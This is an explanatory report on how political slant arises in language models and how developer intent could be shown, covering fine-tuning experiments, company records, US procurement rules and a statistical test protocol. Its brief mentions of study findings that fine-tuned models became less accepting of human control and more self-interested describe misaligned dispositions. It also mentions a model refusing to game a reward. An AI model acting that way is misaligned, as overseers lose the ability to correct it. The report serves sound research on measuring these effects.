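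Data that a business might use had similar effects. Training on only 62 questions and answers about matters such as pricing and portfolios produced about three quarters of the original shift in either direction, depending on which side the answers took. Fifty examples of workplace advice that emphasised systemic causes and the affected employee's perspective moved the model 0.152 to the left. Someone who fine-tuned a model for a human resources product could therefore change its answers about crime without knowing it.

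GPT-4.1 generally moved right politically after training on 100 answers that favoured country music, and it moved left after training on answers that favoured pop, indie and hip-hop. Terry's sports teams produced no such split, so a cultural association in the training data doesn't reliably shift a model's politics to match.

*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) investigates the mechanism behind such spillovers. The researchers fine-tuned four models on six political topics and compared the activity of individual neurons before and after, looking for "general political neurons" and neurons specific to one topic.

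Graham and colleagues also found that training a model on right-leaning economics made both hard-right and hard-left answers more common, a change that does not fit on a left-right scale. They asked questions designed to elicit extreme views and rated the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1. The trained model scored 0.28 on the questions about hard-right views, compared with 0.09 for the original, and 0.31 on the questions about hard-left views, compared with 0.11. This suggests that the training also weakened the model's general restraint.

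Some of the movement may have come from the words "left" and "right". On questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, the original model chose the option associated with "right" 47% of the time. The three versions trained on right-leaning economics did so 54% or 55% of the time, and the three left-leaning versions 39% to 42%. Choices between east and west did not change. Since the questions about direction aren't political, a change in a model's answers after political training isn't necessarily a change in political views.

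The size of the side effect is less certain than its direction. Judges from other developers rated the answers almost identically, but the same experiment shifted Google's Gemma 3 only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-trained model kept about half its shift, while the right-trained model still differed significantly from the original in only two of ten categories. A commercial developer's training mix is much larger and more varied, so a small politically slanted part might have less effect.

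### Swapping data between two models

Fine-tuning one model on different datasets shows what the data can change, but not how much of the finished model's behavior comes from pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) varied both the pretrained model and the fine-tuning dataset. They studied cognitive biases, not politics. One example is the framing effect, in which a treatment seems better when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate".

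The design, which they call cross-tuning, works as follows:

1. Choose two pretrained models that normally receive different instruction data and end up with different biases. The researchers used OLMo and Google's T5.
2. Fine-tune each model on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other model's data. This gives four combinations.
3. Repeat each combination with three training seeds, which gives 12 fine-tuned models.
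4. Measure all the biases in each model, in this case 32 of them, and treat the scores as the model's profile.
5. Check whether the profiles are more alike among models with the same pretrained parent or among models with the same instruction data.

The profiles followed the parent more closely than the instruction data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of each group resemble one another more than they resemble the other group. Grouping the models by parent gave 0.104, while grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on shared datasets.

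The parent model explains the profiles better than the instruction data does, but both silhouette scores are low, so neither explains them very well. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text. The researchers also used LoRA and cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000, which may have given the instruction data less influence than it would have in full training.

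Some biases were close to zero in one run and much larger in another, although only the seed had changed. Averaging the three runs gave more stable estimates, which correlated with the biases of the originally released models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. If political slant varies similarly, a difference between two single training runs could easily be due to chance.

Here is an invented example of how the design could work for politics. Model A scores −4 with its own post-training data, and model B scores 0 with its own. After the swap, A scores −3 with B's data, and B scores −1 with A's data. A is 3 points to the left of B with either dataset, so 3 of the original 4 points follow the parent. The remaining point follows the post-training data, because A's data gives a score 1 point to the left of B's data with either parent.

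A slant that follows the pretrained model could still result from the developer's choices, because developers also choose and filter their pretraining text. The swap would only show which stage of training to examine for the decision. It also requires both companies' pretrained models and post-training data, which most commercial developers keep private. Because political opinions may be easier to change than cognitive biases, the result for OLMo and T5 doesn't predict whether a political slant would follow the pretrained model.

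### Fine-tuned models as reference points

Researchers can also train partisan models to calibrate a test. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, and compared them with the originals on 105 political statements. They used item response theory, a statistical method that gives more weight to the statements that best distinguish between the models. Their analysis first estimates how likely a model is to avoid answering, then the political lean of the answers it does give.

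The ordinary models often avoided answering, which led Wachter and colleagues to question earlier claims of partisan bias. Separating avoidance from opinion is useful, but the method treats repeated answers from the same model as if they came from separate test-takers. The 630 answers to each statement came from only six models, so the weights may not suit other models.

The partisan versions also received partisan system prompts during the test. The liberal version's prompt, for instance, told it to align with principles such as social justice and equality. Bućan and colleagues produced large shifts in seven models with instructions alone, so the difference between the liberal and conservative versions can't be attributed to fine-tuning. Testing the fine-tuned models without those prompts, and the original models with them, would separate the two causes.

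With that correction, reference models could solve a common problem in audits of commercial chatbots. If a test finds no difference between two versions of a product, either there is no difference or the test can't detect one. A tester could first try the test on models deliberately trained to differ. If it can't tell a liberal reference model from a conservative one, its failure to find a subtler change in a product is weak evidence that nothing changed.

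### Training for consistency

Training can also reduce a political asymmetry, as *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The researchers measured whether the model gave the same treatment to paired requests about opposing subjects, such as criticising socialism and criticising capitalism. A model might, for example, add more caveats to one answer, or blame a doctrine in one case and only a few extremists in the other.

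They trained Qwen by reinforcement learning on roughly 500 prompts for balance and another 500 for helpfulness. For each topic in the balance set, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. It then rated Qwen's answers against those two on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), and answers halfway between them earned the most reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score so that Qwen couldn't do well by refusing or giving an empty answer.

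With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the score for balanced treatment rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the score for helpfulness rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the commercial models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6% respectively. The training also had effects beyond the training prompts, as the trained model came closer to valuing lives equally in a test of how models trade off the lives of different groups.

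Phan and colleagues call the second score "helpfulness consistency", but it is the average helpfulness of all the answers. A model that helped one side fully and refused the other would get 50%, as would one that gave both sides partial help. The first score compares the paired answers but doesn't show which side the model favoured. The results therefore show that Qwen's treatment of the two sides became more balanced, but not whether it moved left or right.

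Because Qwen was the same model before and after, the training clearly caused the improvement. Phan and colleagues report that training for helpfulness alone leaves the political asymmetry in place, which is evidence that the improvement didn't come from reinforcement learning in general. The experiment can't show where the asymmetry came from, since training can remove a slant whatever its origin. It does suggest that a remedy can require little training, at least for a model of this size. This matters for the third sense of "deliberate", because a company that has measured a slant and could reduce it with about a thousand prompts is making a choice if it leaves the slant in place.

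## Documents and statements about what developers intended

The training experiments show that a political slant can be a side effect of training for something else, so a slant alone reveals little about what the developer intended. A model slanted by accident could give the same answers as one slanted on purpose, and more tests of those answers couldn't tell the two apart. The evidence of what people at the company wanted is in what they wrote and said.

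### Records that connect a choice to an aim

A record is good evidence of intent if it names a particular choice the developer made and gives a political reason for it. Many records do only one of these, such as a list of training datasets with no explanation of why they were chosen, or an executive's complaint about "woke" chatbots that doesn't mention any specific choice. The table ranks six kinds of record by how closely they usually connect a choice to a political reason, starting with the closest.

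| Record | What it can show | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal messages | Why someone made a change, in words written at the time | Outsiders rarely see them, and one employee may not speak for the company |
| Instructions to human raters | Which political qualities raters had to reward or mark down | The ratings may have had little influence on the finished model |
| System prompts | The exact instructions for political questions | The text may give no reason, and the public version may be incomplete |
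| Behaviour specifications | How the developer wants the model to handle politics | They seldom name a training step |
| Public statements by those in charge | The political result they want | They seldom name a choice, and the speaker may want to please an audience |
| Descriptions of training data | Which text the developer chose | They seldom give a political reason |

As a rule of thumb, a system prompt with an openly partisan instruction is better evidence of what a developer intended than a vague guide for raters, and a message written before a model's release is harder to dismiss than an explanation the company wrote after a controversy.

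### Training for balance

OpenAI's published behaviour specification, the Model Spec, has a section headed "Assume an objective point of view", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

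The objectivity rule in OpenAI's Model Spec is some evidence against a hidden partisan aim, but it is weak, because a company with such an aim could publish the same words. It also doesn't show which political answers OpenAI's raters rewarded. And the models don't always follow the document. When OpenAI released a revised version, it reported that its models followed the Model Spec much better than its best system from the previous May, but still had "significant room for growth". An answer that breaks the objectivity rule may therefore result from a training failure rather than a secret policy.

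People can also read too much into changes of wording. In January 2025, OpenAI removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from its proposals for US AI policy, as The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model* (2025) reports. The company said it was streamlining the document and that its other documentation still covered the point. The deletion does little to show whether OpenAI had given up on neutrality, because it concerned a policy paper and no particular model.

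Anthropic's account is more informative because it names a training step. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", a form of reinforcement learning that rewards Claude for answers closer to a set of written traits. Anthropic says it has trained models on political traits since early 2024. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Anthropic also puts instructions about balance in the system prompt of its own chatbot.

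Anthropic chose each of these traits with a political aim, so they are deliberately political. For example, it decided that Claude should not share its opinions on abortion and gun control. But the stated aim is a model that neither side can claim as its own, so the traits are not evidence that Anthropic favours a side.

Training a model for political balance can still move it left or right. Suppose that, on a scale where negative means left, a model would score −3 without this training and scores −1 with it. The training moved the model two points to the right, and the developer wanted a move of that kind. Yet the model still leans left, and nobody was trying to build a conservative one. Anyone who says that a developer "intended" a slant should therefore specify whether they mean the direction of the change or the position the developer wanted the model to reach.

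A policy of balance can also favour a side through the topics it covers. One of Anthropic's traits concerns issues on which "reasonable people can disagree", and someone has to decide which issues those are. A record of how the company settled borderline cases would reveal more about its politics than the trait does.

Anthropic's post appeared in November 2025, after President Trump had barred federal agencies from buying "woke" AI and David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, had accused the company of pushing liberal ideology (Fortune, 2025). That pressure may explain the timing of the post, but it can't explain training that began in early 2024. The evidence for that date is mostly Anthropic's own statements. Fortune notes that a company post from February 2024 mentions testing for bias, which is better evidence of testing than of training. Before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic gave a similar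 account and said that the principle of equal treatment comes from Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the model's values.

### Meta's plan to correct a left lean

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it wrote that all leading language models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics. It said its goal was to remove bias from its models, according to Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025). If a model starts to the left of neutral, removing its bias means moving it right, so Meta's statement implies a direction, which an ordinary promise of neutrality doesn't. Meta's concern here was specifically left-leaning political bias, which 404 Media contrasts with the large body of research on bias by race, gender and nationality.

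In the statement, Meta doesn't name a dataset, a rating rule or a prompt that it changed. Its motive is also disputed. Experts told Axios that the company appeared to be catering to the right's campaign against "woke" AI, and Gizmodo connects the change to Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win favour with the Trump administration. Both explanations are plausible, but they rest on timing. The statement shows that Meta wanted less of a left lean, but internal messages would be needed to show why.

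Meta blamed the lean on "the types of training data available on the internet". Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset they examined, which fits this explanation, but none of those datasets was Llama 4's. As Gizmodo points out, Meta has not disclosed that model's data, so outsiders can't check the claim. The statement does make it harder for Meta to claim it didn't know its earlier models might lean left.

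Llama 4 also came last of six models in Anthropic's test of whether a model treats opposing political requests equally well. It scored 66%, while the other five scored between 89% and 97%. Anthropic competes with Meta and used Claude as the main grader, although it found broadly similar results when GPT-5 graded a sample. The score doesn't measure whether a model leans left or right, so it can't show whether Meta moved Llama in the direction it wanted. But it suggests that Meta's announcement, like Gab's description of Arya, was a poor guide to the model's answers.

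### Elon Musk's aims and the instructions to xAI's tutors

Grok 4 scored 96% on the same test, though its owner has been far more open about wanting a political result. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, links Grok's behaviour partly to Musk's wish to avoid anything "woke". Musk's statements that he wants Grok closer to his own views show his aim, but rarely what anyone did to achieve it.

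For *Inside Grok's war on woke*, Business Insider reporters reviewed internal xAI documents and spoke with seven current and former employees. In a training document, xAI told its data annotators, whom it calls "tutors", to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The sample prompts used in training included a question about whether it is possible to be racist against white people.

Of the four companies, xAI is therefore the one with the strongest documentary evidence of an intended political slant. Its owner stated a political aim, and the company gave matching instructions to the people who shaped its training data. Anthropic's traits mention conservatives and liberals together, whereas the passages Business Insider quotes from xAI's document name only faults that conservatives usually complain about.

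xAI could still reply that it was correcting a slant that came from web text, much as Meta said it was doing. The document is better evidence that xAI wanted to move Grok away from the left than that it wanted Grok to favor the right. It also doesn't show how much the tutors' work changed Grok's answers. The replay of Grok's system prompts showed that instructions added after training could account for many of the political shifts of mid-2025.

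Another sample prompt asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Critics of "woke" AI often use this question as a test, and the executive order discussed below cites one model's answer to a similar question. If a company trains its model on well-known test questions, the model's answers to them are weak evidence of its political slant on other questions.

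### A federal rule that turns on intent

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The neutrality principle requires models to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also requires that developers not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

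A slant that arose as a side effect wouldn't break the ban on intentional encoding, although an agency might still decide that the model was not neutral. A deliberate slant might be allowed if the developer disclosed it. The order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. xAI's instruction not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims was in a public file, so a lawyer could argue that users had ready access to it.

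The order also infers intent from outputs. It says that one major model changed the race or sex of historical figures because its developer had trained it to put DEI ahead of accuracy. The order cites no record of such a decision, though the claim may be true. Brookings argues that the White House has pressed companies to align their products with conservative beliefs "under the guise of neutrality". The order partly supports this criticism, because the only dogma it names is one that conservatives oppose.

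### What vendors have to disclose

The White House's budget office told agencies how to apply the order in OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo of December 11, 2025. Its restatement of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies have to request at least the following from a vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
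- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training process, known risks and test scores
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

If the intended use calls for it, agencies may also ask for information such as system prompts, content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, changes made to comply with a non-federal law, and any fine-tuning by a company that resells the model. Where practicable, agencies should not demand model weights. OMB gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies, and the memo expires after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

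The order and the memo were both still in force in October 2026, though the wording that agencies put into contracts changed during the year. That October, the Pentagon told buyers in its own memo that compliance was mandatory and gave them template contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, began with a strict draft clause. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan judgments, omitted the order's exception for judgments that users can see, and made contractors responsible for models that other companies had built. Contractors objected to a later draft that kept some of these burdens. One trade group wrote that contractors that had not built the models themselves "cannot as a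 general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

The final version of GSA's AI contract clause requires contractors to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, rather than banning them from embedding partisan judgments. The government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause took effect on October 19, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

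The Department of Energy (2026), in a letter to its contracting officers with the same title as OMB's memo, also focused mainly on outputs. Under its clause, a system must not systematically favour any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, and the contractor must recheck this every year. A ban on intentionally embedding partisan framing remains, but as one item among many. This shift is understandable, since a contracting officer can run paired prompts far more easily than find out what a developer intended.

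The required disclosures would rarely prove intent, because an acceptable use policy covers what customers may do with a model, and a model card seldom includes the political reasoning behind a training decision. The optional items are more useful. A partisan instruction in a system prompt would be strong evidence of intent, but a neutral prompt wouldn't rule intent out, because the developer could have put the same preference into the training ratings. Bias tests can show that a company knew of a slant before it released the model. GSA's draft would have gone further by letting the government request existing documentation of known political biases. A record of changes made to satisfy a state law could show that the company's aim was compliance.

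Neither of OMB's lists mentions internal messages or instructions to raters, the two kinds of record at the top of the table. An agency might obtain rater instructions by asking about post-training, but it isn't required to ask. A developer with a partisan aim could therefore hand over every required document without revealing that aim, so handing them over doesn't prove that a developer had no such aim.

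### The Missouri letters

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. The complaint centred on one prompt, "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." His office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* accuses four chatbots of misleading answers but says that only three, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini, ranked Trump last. It gives no ranking by the fourth, Microsoft's Copilot. It also complains about Gemini's answers on the country's founding.

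Bailey wrote that the chatbots appeared to "deliberately down rank" Trump, and asked for explanations and internal records under Missouri's consumer protection law. But the press release contains no evidence of how any company trained its model. It doesn't report how often anyone asked the question, whether rewording it changed the ranking, or how the models ranked presidents on other subjects.

The three chatbots are unlikely to have all put Trump last by chance, which would happen only once in 125 attempts if each ordered the five presidents at random. But their agreement doesn't point to intent, because rival companies' models may have learned from similar news coverage. The chatbots' answers referred to "shylock", an antisemitic slur, and to the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, according to The Forward's *After AI chatbots rank Trump low on antisemitism*. Bailey pointed instead to Trump's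 moving the US embassy to Jerusalem and to the Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states. A ranking based on remarks and associations can differ from one based on policy toward Israel, and the prompt didn't specify which to use.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* treats Bailey's letters to the chatbot companies as government pressure and says they amount to a complaint that the companies don't censor their chatbots enough. If a company had responded by training its model to rank Trump higher, that would have been a deliberate and clearly documented political change. The letters demanded records and reported no findings. It is unclear whether the companies handed any over, and Bailey is no longer attorney general.

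### When companies keep the records

Bailey's defenders can reasonably reply that the best evidence of intent is inside the companies, which decide what to release. If critics must have internal messages before they draw conclusions, a company can protect itself from the accusation by publishing nothing. Meta, for example, attributed its models' left lean to data that it didn't disclose.

Repeated tests that show a large slant give a regulator or a journalist good reason to demand records of how it arose, and a careful audit would have made Missouri's demand much stronger. Outputs alone can occasionally support a conclusion about intent, when they are too specific to have an ordinary explanation. For example, Grok's remarks about "white genocide" under posts about baseball made a deliberate edit likely even before xAI confirmed that someone had changed the prompt.

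Secrecy is weak evidence of a partisan aim, because companies also have commercial reasons to withhold training records. For example, if 95% of developers with a partisan aim and 90% of those without one would keep their rating instructions private, someone who thought a partisan aim was 50% likely should raise that to only about 51% on learning that a company does so.

Withholding only political material can reveal more about a company's intentions than withholding everything. Ordinary commercial caution is a weaker explanation when a company publishes its rating instructions for every subject except politics, or releases a system prompt without the political lines. Even then, the company might be hiding an embarrassing mistake rather than a deliberate slant. A regulator with legal powers could settle the matter by asking for a few specific documents, such as the political rating guidelines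 for one model and the messages in which staff approved them.

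## An experiment that could verify the claim

Suppose critics say that a developer gave its chatbot a left-wing slant by fine-tuning it on a particular dataset, D. Internal messages could show why the developer chose D, but not whether D changed the chatbot's answers. To find that out, someone has to train the model both with D and without it, then give both versions the same political test. The developer or an outside auditor with access to its training files could do this.

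The closest published template is Kaplan's (2026) *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which does not address politics. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. The tests measured whether the models had become more self-interested, less accepting of human control, or more willing to help with harmful requests. Several parts of that experiment can also be used to study political slant.

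### The protocol

| Step | Explanation that it removes |
|---|---|
| Fix the prompts, the score and the main comparison before training | The tester picked whichever prompts or scores showed a slant |
| Start every copy of the model from one checkpoint, with the same settings | The copies already differed before training on D |
| Train some copies with D and some without it | The slant was already in the checkpoint, or came from other data |
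| Train more copies with non-political text in place of D, equal in size and style | Any extra fine-tuning would have moved the score |
| Repeat each kind of training with several seeds | The difference arose by chance in training |
| Give every copy the same wordings, askers and formats | The copies faced different questions, or the effect belongs to one wording |
| Ask mirrored left and right versions of each question | The copies became more inclined to agree |
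| Add non-political questions | The copies became more opinionated about everything |
| Hide from the scorers which copy wrote each answer | The scorers found what they expected |

The prompt population could be 200 issues from a source the tester doesn't control, such as the bills before a legislature. The plan should also specify which kinds of users are asking, because a model can change its answers to conservatives without changing its answers to anonymous users.

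Kaplan's experiment shows why the tester should commit to the questions early. Kaplan tested seven traits in a preliminary run, then chose the two that changed most for the main study and wrote new questions for them. The drop in measured self-interest, one of the two traits, shrank from about 18 percentage points to 12. A trait chosen because it changed a lot in a small test will often change less in the next one.

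The plan also needs a rule for missing answers. Kamal and colleagues discarded a whole questionnaire whenever a model failed to answer one of its items, and so lost 187 of 2,880 planned results. If copies trained on D refuse more often, discarding their refusals would distort the comparison, so it is safer to report refusals as a separate outcome.

Mirrored questions keep a general rise in agreement from being scored as a political shift. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a copy's agreement with both "the government should raise taxes on high earners" and "the government should cut taxes on high earners" rises from 50% to 70%. The copy has only become more agreeable, though the first question alone would suggest a move to the left. Scoring each issue by the difference between the two answers gives zero before and after fine-tuning.

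With 200 mirrored pairs, ten wordings, three askers and two formats, each copy produces 24,000 answers, and fifteen copies produce 360,000. If that is too many to collect, a tester can sample the combinations, as Debevc and colleagues did, provided every copy gets the same sample.

If the model can reason before answering, the test formats should include reasoning on and reasoning off. In Kaplan's experiment, when both models could reason first, a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice looked almost the same as one trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the desired answer to questions about self-interest 30 points less often. A political test that used only one setting could miss a change of that size.

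### Matching the training

The protocol produces three groups of copies. The "D copies" train on D, the "no-D copies" do not, and the "neutral copies" train on non-political text instead. The main comparison is between the D copies and the neutral copies, because Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on non-political text can also shift a political score. Comparing the neutral copies with the no-D copies shows how large that shift is.

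Fine-tuning can change other behaviour as well. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points in Kaplan's Llama model and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off.

The neutral text has to resemble D in everything except its politics. If D consists of short, confident replies to political questions, the neutral text should consist of short, confident replies about something like cooking or travel. For a second experiment, on financial advice, Kaplan had only the risky answers, so another model wrote prudent answers of similar length and tone to the same questions. A close match also helps hide the copies' identities from scorers, who might otherwise recognise the D copies by their style.

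Another group could train on D with the left and right positions swapped in a random half of its examples. This would keep D's topics and vocabulary but remove its lean. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a similar control. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on political answers with labels describing their perspective, and trained another version with the labels shuffled, to separate the effect of the labels' meaning from the effect of extra text in the prompt.

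The case for D becomes stronger if more of it produces a larger shift and a reversed version produces the opposite shift. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports such an experiment on grammar. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on data that amplified, weakened or reversed a grammatical pattern, or on control data, with five seeds each. The average change was +0.73 for amplified, −0.43 for weakened, −0.29 for reversed and +0.03 for control data. The change was in the predicted direction for every seed.

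If the developer trained on D and then used reinforcement learning, every copy needs the same reinforcement learning afterwards, because later training can strengthen or erase D's effects. The copies must also start from the developer's own checkpoint, because another model, such as a small open one, may respond quite differently to D.

Finally, the tester should give the released chatbot the same test. Suppose it scores 0.12 further left than the checkpoint did before fine-tuning, and the D copies score 0.10 further left than the neutral copies. D then explains most of the change. If the D copies scored only 0.02 further left, D would explain only a small part of the change, and it would be wrong to say that D gave the chatbot its slant.

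### Checking the scorers

Before comparing the groups, the tester can check whether the test finds differences where none exist. Kaplan asked every model every question twice and compared the two sets of answers. On self-interest, the difference was statistically significant for 2 of 40 versions tested, about as many as chance would produce.

The scorer in that study was a Llama model, as was one of the two models tested. The other came from a different family. Kaplan and an AI assistant labelled sample replies without seeing the scorer's labels, and its labels matched theirs on 96% of replies that took a clear position. When it scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise came from the tested models' randomness, so adding questions would have improved precision more than using a better scorer.

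Political answers are harder to score because people disagree about where the centre is. If a scorer misplaces the centre by the same amount for every answer, the error cancels when scores are compared. But a scorer that recognises left-leaning arguments more easily than right-leaning ones could distort the difference between scores. Comparing scores given by people with different politics, or by models from different developers, can help detect this.

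### Why each dataset needs several training runs

Two copies trained on the same data can differ, because the seed affects matters such as the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. Suppose the D copies average 0.10 further left than the neutral copies. The difference varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across 200 independent prompts. The average slant of copies trained on the same data varies from seed to seed, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With five seeds in each group, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the 0.10, is:

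**√(0.30²/200 + 2 × 0.05²/5) = 0.038**

The term before the plus sign is the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, and the term after it is the uncertainty from the seeds. The 2 is there because both groups have seeds. The effect is 2.6 standard errors, which is reasonably good evidence, since chance alone would rarely produce an effect much larger than 2 standard errors.

| Seeds per group | Prompts | Standard error | Effect in standard errors |
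|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.074 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.071 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.038 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.032 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.031 | 3.2 |

With one seed per group, raising the number of prompts from 200 to 10,000 barely helps. It measures the two copies more precisely but doesn't show how another copy trained on the same data would have turned out.

A tester with one D copy and one neutral copy can't measure the seed-to-seed spread, so they would probably leave it out of the formula. The standard error would then be 0.30/√200, or 0.021, and the effect would appear to be 4.7 standard errors.

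That figure is correct for the claim that these two existing models differ, which needs no extra seeds, but wrong for the claim that the data caused the difference. With a seed-to-seed spread of 0.05, two copies trained on identical data would typically differ by about 0.07 (√2 × 0.05), so a gap of 0.10 between two single copies could easily be chance.

Averaging over several seeds is the practical way to separate the effect of D from accidents of training. This is true even if the tester cares only about the released chatbot. Training once with D and once without, both times from the chatbot's original seed, wouldn't reproduce the same accidents, because removing D changes which examples the model sees and when.

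The tester can also calculate beforehand how small an effect the experiment could detect. Kaplan uses 2.8 standard errors, the effect size a test would detect 80% of the time. In the invented example, this effect size is 0.11 with five seeds and 0.21 with one, so even the five-seed experiment would miss a true effect of 0.10 about a quarter of the time.

How much results vary between seeds depends on what the test measures. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on the same data with three different seeds. Its accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change of data or method they tried, which invalidated five conclusions they had written down. They estimated that confirming their largest effect would take about 11 seeds per group, and an effect half that size about 40. But the model wrote its reasoning in Greek, as intended,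 with all three seeds.

Other results also differ in how much the seed matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. When Kaplan repeated the training on entirely harmful advice with a second seed, the drop on the self-interest questions was 12.4 points instead of 12.1. None of these figures is for political slant, so a tester would have to measure directly how much slant varies between seeds.

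### Why prompts on one issue count as a group

The calculation assumes 200 independent prompts. Ten questions about immigration aren't independent, because whatever makes a model lean left on one of them will probably affect the other nine. If D contains many examples about immigration, all ten questions may be measuring the same change.

Suppose that the 200 prompts cover only 20 issues, with ten prompts each, and that the differences for prompts on the same issue correlate at 0.5. The uncertainty from the prompts, measured as a variance, is then larger by a factor of:

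**1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5**

The 200 prompts provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. With five seeds per group, the standard error rises from 0.038 to 0.059, so the same effect of 0.10 is 1.7 standard errors instead of 2.6.

Corrections of this size occur in practice. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that the standard error for a reading test with many questions about each passage tripled after allowing for the shared passages. For a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled after allowing for the repetition. Translations and paraphrases of a political question aren't independent questions either.

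Paraphrases are still useful because they show whether an effect depends on one wording. The tester can average all the answers on an issue and treat each issue as one observation. Adding issues then reduces the uncertainty about the whole prompt population, while adding paraphrases improves only the measurement of each issue.

The tester should also compare the copies issue by issue, because subtracting one copy's score from the other's on the same issue removes much of the variation between issues. If each copy's scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 across issues and the two sets correlate at 0.5, the differences also have a standard deviation of 0.30. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give 0.42.

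### What outsiders can do with less access

Few outsiders will get a developer's checkpoints and training data. They can still test parts of the claim, depending on their access:

| Access | What a tester can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Measure a slant, compare products and watch for changes | Which choice produced the slant |
| Dated versions | Measure the change between two releases | Which of the changes between the releases mattered |
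| Open weights | Fine-tune copies on D and compare the models' internal workings | How D would have acted within the original training |
| The full training pipeline | Run the whole protocol | What the developer intended |

A tester who can see only a model's outputs may still be able to run a training experiment, because some companies let customers fine-tune their models. Fine-tuning a finished chatbot on D would show whether D can shift its political slant, but the chatbot may already have been trained on D. Dated versions of a model are most useful when the developer keeps old ones available and documents each change. If D was the only thing added between two versions, comparing them comes close to the main experiment, although with only one random seed for each version.

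Fully open projects provide the pipeline access that makes such an experiment possible. Ceron and colleagues sampled 193,447 of the examples used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and classified 2,863 as left-leaning and 242 as right-leaning. Someone could classify the whole dataset, replace the political examples with neutral ones and repeat the training. Because political examples make up only about 1.6% of the sample, the result would also show whether a small share of them can have a large effect.

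### Comparing activations

A tester with access to the weights can look for changes that no prompt has revealed. At each layer, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The tester can give the same text to the model before and after fine-tuning, then subtract one set of activations from the other to see what the training changed inside the model.

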